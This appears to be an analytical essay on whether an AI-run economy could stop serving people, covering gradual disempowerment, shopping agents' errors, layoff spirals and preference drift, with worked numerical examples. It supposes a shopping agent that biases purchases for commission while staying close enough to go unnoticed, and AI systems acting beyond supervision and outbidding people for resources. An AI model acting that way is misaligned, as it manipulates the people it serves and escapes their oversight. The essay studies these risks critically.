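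This reply is strong, but it has gaps. The customer doesn't have to be a person. A philanthropist could leave money to an automated foundation that buys mathematical research forever, and part of the economy would then serve the foundation. Alexander expects such buyers to matter only in proportion to their money, perhaps 0.1% of the total. Investors can also cover a company's bills for years before any customer pays. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, put investment in AI at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. The companies building data centres expect people and businesses to pay for the results eventually, but they can build far more than customers are paying for yet.

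Alexander also worries about long supply chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each serves the next one slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no consumer wants. If each link passed on 99% of what the consumer wanted, only 37% would be left after a hundred links. The essay's example is a plan to put floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in market data. But the errors don't have to accumulate, because a company that serves its customer badly tends to lose the customer.

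### Why owners would go without

Since software can't own property, people own the steel company and the robot company, perhaps through several layers of funds, and they can demand a dividend or sell the land. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that if AI agents ran companies that people owned, an owner would have little reason to let the company's assets serve an AI whose goals differed from the owner's.

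Owners forgo consumption for ordinary reasons. They save for old age or for their children, they enjoy controlling a large company, or they already have more than they can spend. The last reason could become common if the economy grows much faster than the population. Alexander imagines people so rich that they order glacier water from Pluto, which would be absurdly wasteful but still human consumption.

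Even if most owners want to spend, competition might favour those who don't. Suppose two companies each start with $100 and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests all its earnings, while the second pays 60% of them to its owner and reinvests the rest. After fifty years, the first company is worth about $11,700 and the second about $710, so the first has 94% of their combined value.

This doesn't yet separate production from people. The first company still has an owner, who could start taking more than $1,100 a year at any time. The argument holds only if owners and their heirs keep choosing not to, and if the 10% return lasts, which is doubtful once the company makes up most of the economy and has to find buyers for all it produces. The second owner isn't poor either, since the yearly payment has risen from $6 to about $43.

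*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market that can fail even though consumers own all the companies and want to consume. In the model, machines produce both consumer goods and new machines, and software in each machine sets the split. An efficient machine makes one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to people. If a small software error leads some machines to make 1.01 replacements, and each copy has the same error, there will be about 145 times as many of them after 500 rounds, provided nothing holds them back.

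If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, they pay less for faulty machines, and the fault dies out. But if buyers can judge a machine only by an imperfect measure of its output, small faults are hard to spot. As the fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying, so some fault is always small enough to spread. Larger faults can then follow. Unless the measure is perfect, the model's only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero.

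This is the best argument that ownership alone might not protect people, because no owner chooses the outcome. But it assumes that machines copy their own faults and that buyers respond only through prices, and the model includes no one who looks at the economy as a whole and intervenes. Real owners and regulators could inspect the software, recall a whole product line, or notice that the shops were getting emptier.

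### Losing income and losing choice

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy without any sudden takeover by AI. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People therefore influence the economy both as buyers and as workers, mostly without trying. They also use that influence deliberately when they boycott a company, go on strike or buy products that match their values.

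AI could weaken this influence by taking over paid work, which would leave people with less to spend, or by taking over decisions about what to buy, and either could happen without the other.

| | Person has enough income | Person has little income |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses the goods | Today's comfortable shopper | Laid-off worker who compares every price |
| Agent chooses the goods | The invented household | Laid-off worker whose agent shops with a small allowance |

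Government payments can replace lost income, but they don't help a person whose agent buys the wrong things. A more faithful agent solves that problem, but it still can't buy groceries if its owner has no money.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a severe one. In the milder outcome, people stay well off through shares, government payments or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Nearly all economic activity might eventually go into running AI systems for purposes that mean nothing to people. The owner in the fifty-year example is in roughly this position, with seven times the original wealth but only 6% of the total. In the severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land rose twentyfold over those fifty years, that owner's wealth would buy about a third as much land as at the start.

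The milder outcome seems easier to reach, since it requires only that the machine part of the economy grow faster. The severe one requires AI systems, or companies nobody effectively controls, to hold resources and bid against people for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI will act too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and because companies that insist on close supervision will lose to those that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

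Governments could tax the machines and give people the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. They compare this to countries that live on oil income, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process and concludes that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. The comparison with oil states may be too gloomy for established democracies, because their voters would still have elections, which many oil states lack.

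### When agents' mistakes change prices

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two kinds of damage that can occur when people keep their income but let agents choose what they buy. An agent may make mistakes, as a person might, and buy a worse bundle of goods than its owner would have chosen. If many agents make mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want, leading producers to respond to the agents' errors.

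The second kind of damage depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 households each want ten bars of soap a year. If each agent buys two too many or two too few at random, total sales will usually stay within about 130 bars of the 10,000 that people want, and soap makers will hardly notice. If every agent buys two too many, sales rise to 12,000. The price goes up or factories expand, and households that shop for themselves pay more too.

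Hadfield and Koh say prices stay reliable if each consumer is a small part of the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The shopping experiments suggest that the mistakes aren't independent, because households that use the same model share its biases.

Agents also help markets work better by comparing prices across many shops with little effort, which pushes sellers to compete. But easy searching can't always make up for a poor understanding of the owner. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a good match for the person they represent. If enough qualities matter, even small errors in the clone leave that person worse off than meeting two people and choosing between them.

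An agent's mistakes can also benefit its owner by lowering prices. Suppose 100 people each value a filter at $14, and the only seller pays $4 to make one. The seller charges $14, so the buyers gain nothing. Now suppose they all use agents that wrongly refuse to pay more than $10, and ten of the agents fail to buy a filter. The seller does best by charging $10, and the other 90 owners gain $4 each. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh showing that distorted choices can leave consumers better off overall by lowering prices. In the model by Guo and colleagues, agents that judged quality correctly let sellers charge more. Counting an agent's errors therefore isn't enough to tell whether it makes its owner better or worse off.

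### When displaced workers stop spending

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026) is about lost income. The investment research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak.

In the memo's account, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers then spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more staff. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, layoffs among well-paid people are especially damaging. Output still grows, but the memo calls it "Ghost GDP" because the money no longer passes through households, and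 machines don't buy discretionary goods. Eventually, even borrowers with excellent credit struggle to pay their mortgages.

In the scenario, shopping agents make things worse. From early 2027 they run in the background without waiting for requests, compare every delivery app, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid card fees. Companies that relied on customers' habits or impatience lose their profits. To match this timeline, agents would have to go from making under 1% of purchases in late November 2026 to handling much of America's routine shopping within months.

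The two mechanisms have different effects on total spending. If an agent avoids a $5 delivery fee, the delivery company loses $5 and the customer has $5 more for something else. That can ruin the company, but it doesn't remove money from the economy. If total spending falls, most of the drop would have to come from the layoffs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give the layoff mechanism a mathematical form. A company that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because that worker also bought from its rivals. With one set of their illustrative figures, a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of any lost wages. The lost spending per task is

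share spent in the industry × share of wages not replaced × wage = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

In an industry of ten equal companies, a company that automates a task saves $70 and loses $3.50 in sales, while the other nine lose a total of $31.50. Leaving aside the cost of installing the AI, the industry still gains $35. With these figures, companies automate too much, but there is no collapse. If workers spent 90% of their income in the industry and recovered only 10% of their wages, the loss would be $81 per task, more than the saving. Each company would still automate, because its own share of the loss would be only $8.10.

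The basic version of the model assumes that company owners spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem persists, but is milder, if owners do spend there. A basic income would raise living standards without changing any company's incentive to automate. Of the policies they examine, only a tax on automation removes the excess automation. But the model covers a single industry, and money that leaves it becomes income elsewhere.

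Citadel Securities' main objection to the idea that spending will collapse is that owners still buy things, invest and pay taxes, even though they spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, as a matter of accounting. Spending could collapse only if AI replaced nearly all human work very quickly, investment didn't absorb the profits and governments did nothing. Citadel also expects computing to become more expensive as companies use more of it, which would slow the layoffs. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before.

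The accounting argument works against "Ghost GDP" but not against Alexander. Investment is one of the items that can rise, so the accounts would balance even in an economy that built only mines and robots.

Other critics accepted most of the scenario's premises but rejected its conclusion. If AI does for $7 what workers did for $100, the $93 saved goes to someone, through lower prices or higher profits. A government facing falling prices and booming production could send people money without causing much inflation. Everyone can lose only if the machines themselves keep the gains, and then the loss of control would be a much bigger problem than a shortage of shoppers. The scenario's AI also seems to need more computing power than would exist by 2028.

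These replies concern economy-wide totals, which are little help to the product manager whose pay has fallen by 75%. Even if prices fell by 20%, the remaining $45,000 would buy only what $56,250 did before. An outcome between prosperity and collapse has also happened before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Factories still found customers during this period. Something similar now seems more plausible than the memo's crash, because it doesn't require profits to go unspent.

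### How wants might drift

These arguments are all about whether people get what they want. An agent that supplies a household for years could also change what the household wants. Kulveit and colleagues note that preferences come largely from culture, so there is no original set of wants to protect. Advertisers, friends and shop displays have always shaped what people want, but now one system could predict a person's wants, supply the goods, and keep the only record of how the person responded.

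Suppose an owner likes dark and light coffee equally. The agent earns a commission on dark coffee, so the share of dark coffee it sends is ten percentage points higher than the share it predicts the owner would choose. The owner gets used to it, and each month their taste moves a fifth of the way towards what arrived:

new taste = old taste + 0.2 × (what arrived − old taste)

The owner's taste shifts by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points a month. The agent then updates its prediction and again adds ten points. After a year the owner would choose dark coffee 74% of the time. The agent is never more than ten points away from what the owner wants that month, so the owner has little reason to complain.

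If the agent added no bias to its prediction, the owner's taste wouldn't shift in this example. Prediction alone might even keep taste from changing, because an owner who receives only the two familiar coffees never discovers a third. If the agent kept its small bias but always worked from the owner's original preferences, the shift would level off at 60%. But some people do change their minds, and this agent would keep sending them coffee based on their old preferences.

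Coffee is a harmless case, but Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about entertainment, companionship and ideas, where AI could test far more variations than people can and find the ones that best exploit psychological weaknesses. Societies have slowly learned to recognize spam and addictive apps, but AI could produce new versions faster than people learn to recognize them. This is speculation about agents that don't yet exist. The closest evidence is the experiment in which chat models promoted sponsored books, but it measured a single choice, and there was no follow-up to see whether those readers liked different books a year later.

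### What would count as evidence

The claims need different tests, because evidence for one can look like evidence for another.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose what people consume | Most orders go through without approval, and many other products would have met the instruction | Owners keep approving orders and often replace the agent's choice |
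| Agents' errors distort prices | A model update changes sales and prices while products and owners' tastes stay the same | Agents buy roughly what owners pick when they compare the products themselves |
| Production stops serving people | For decades output grows but human consumption doesn't, and owners who demand payment can't get it | Companies that reinvested for years later pay their owners or make consumer goods cheaper |
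| Lost wages shrink total spending | Spending falls after AI layoffs, even counting profits, investment and government payments | The money moves to other buyers and the total holds up |
| Agents change people's wants | People randomly given a biased agent still choose differently a year later, when shopping alone | Their choices return to those of people who had no agent |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. That would be a useful measure of how much choosing people have delegated, but it would be of little use for measuring who benefits from production. The household's $60 a month would count as unsupervised spending even though it all goes on coffee, soap and filters. A mining company's spending on new robots would count as supervised if human managers signed every order, even if no consumer ever benefited from the steel.

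A rising share of investment in GDP is just as ambiguous, because in the early years it looks the same whether an economy is saving for a richer future or has stopped serving people. The difference is whether owners can still take their money out. An owner whose agent has reinvested every dollar for a year can test this by telling it to stop and buy coffee, then checking whether the coffee arrives.
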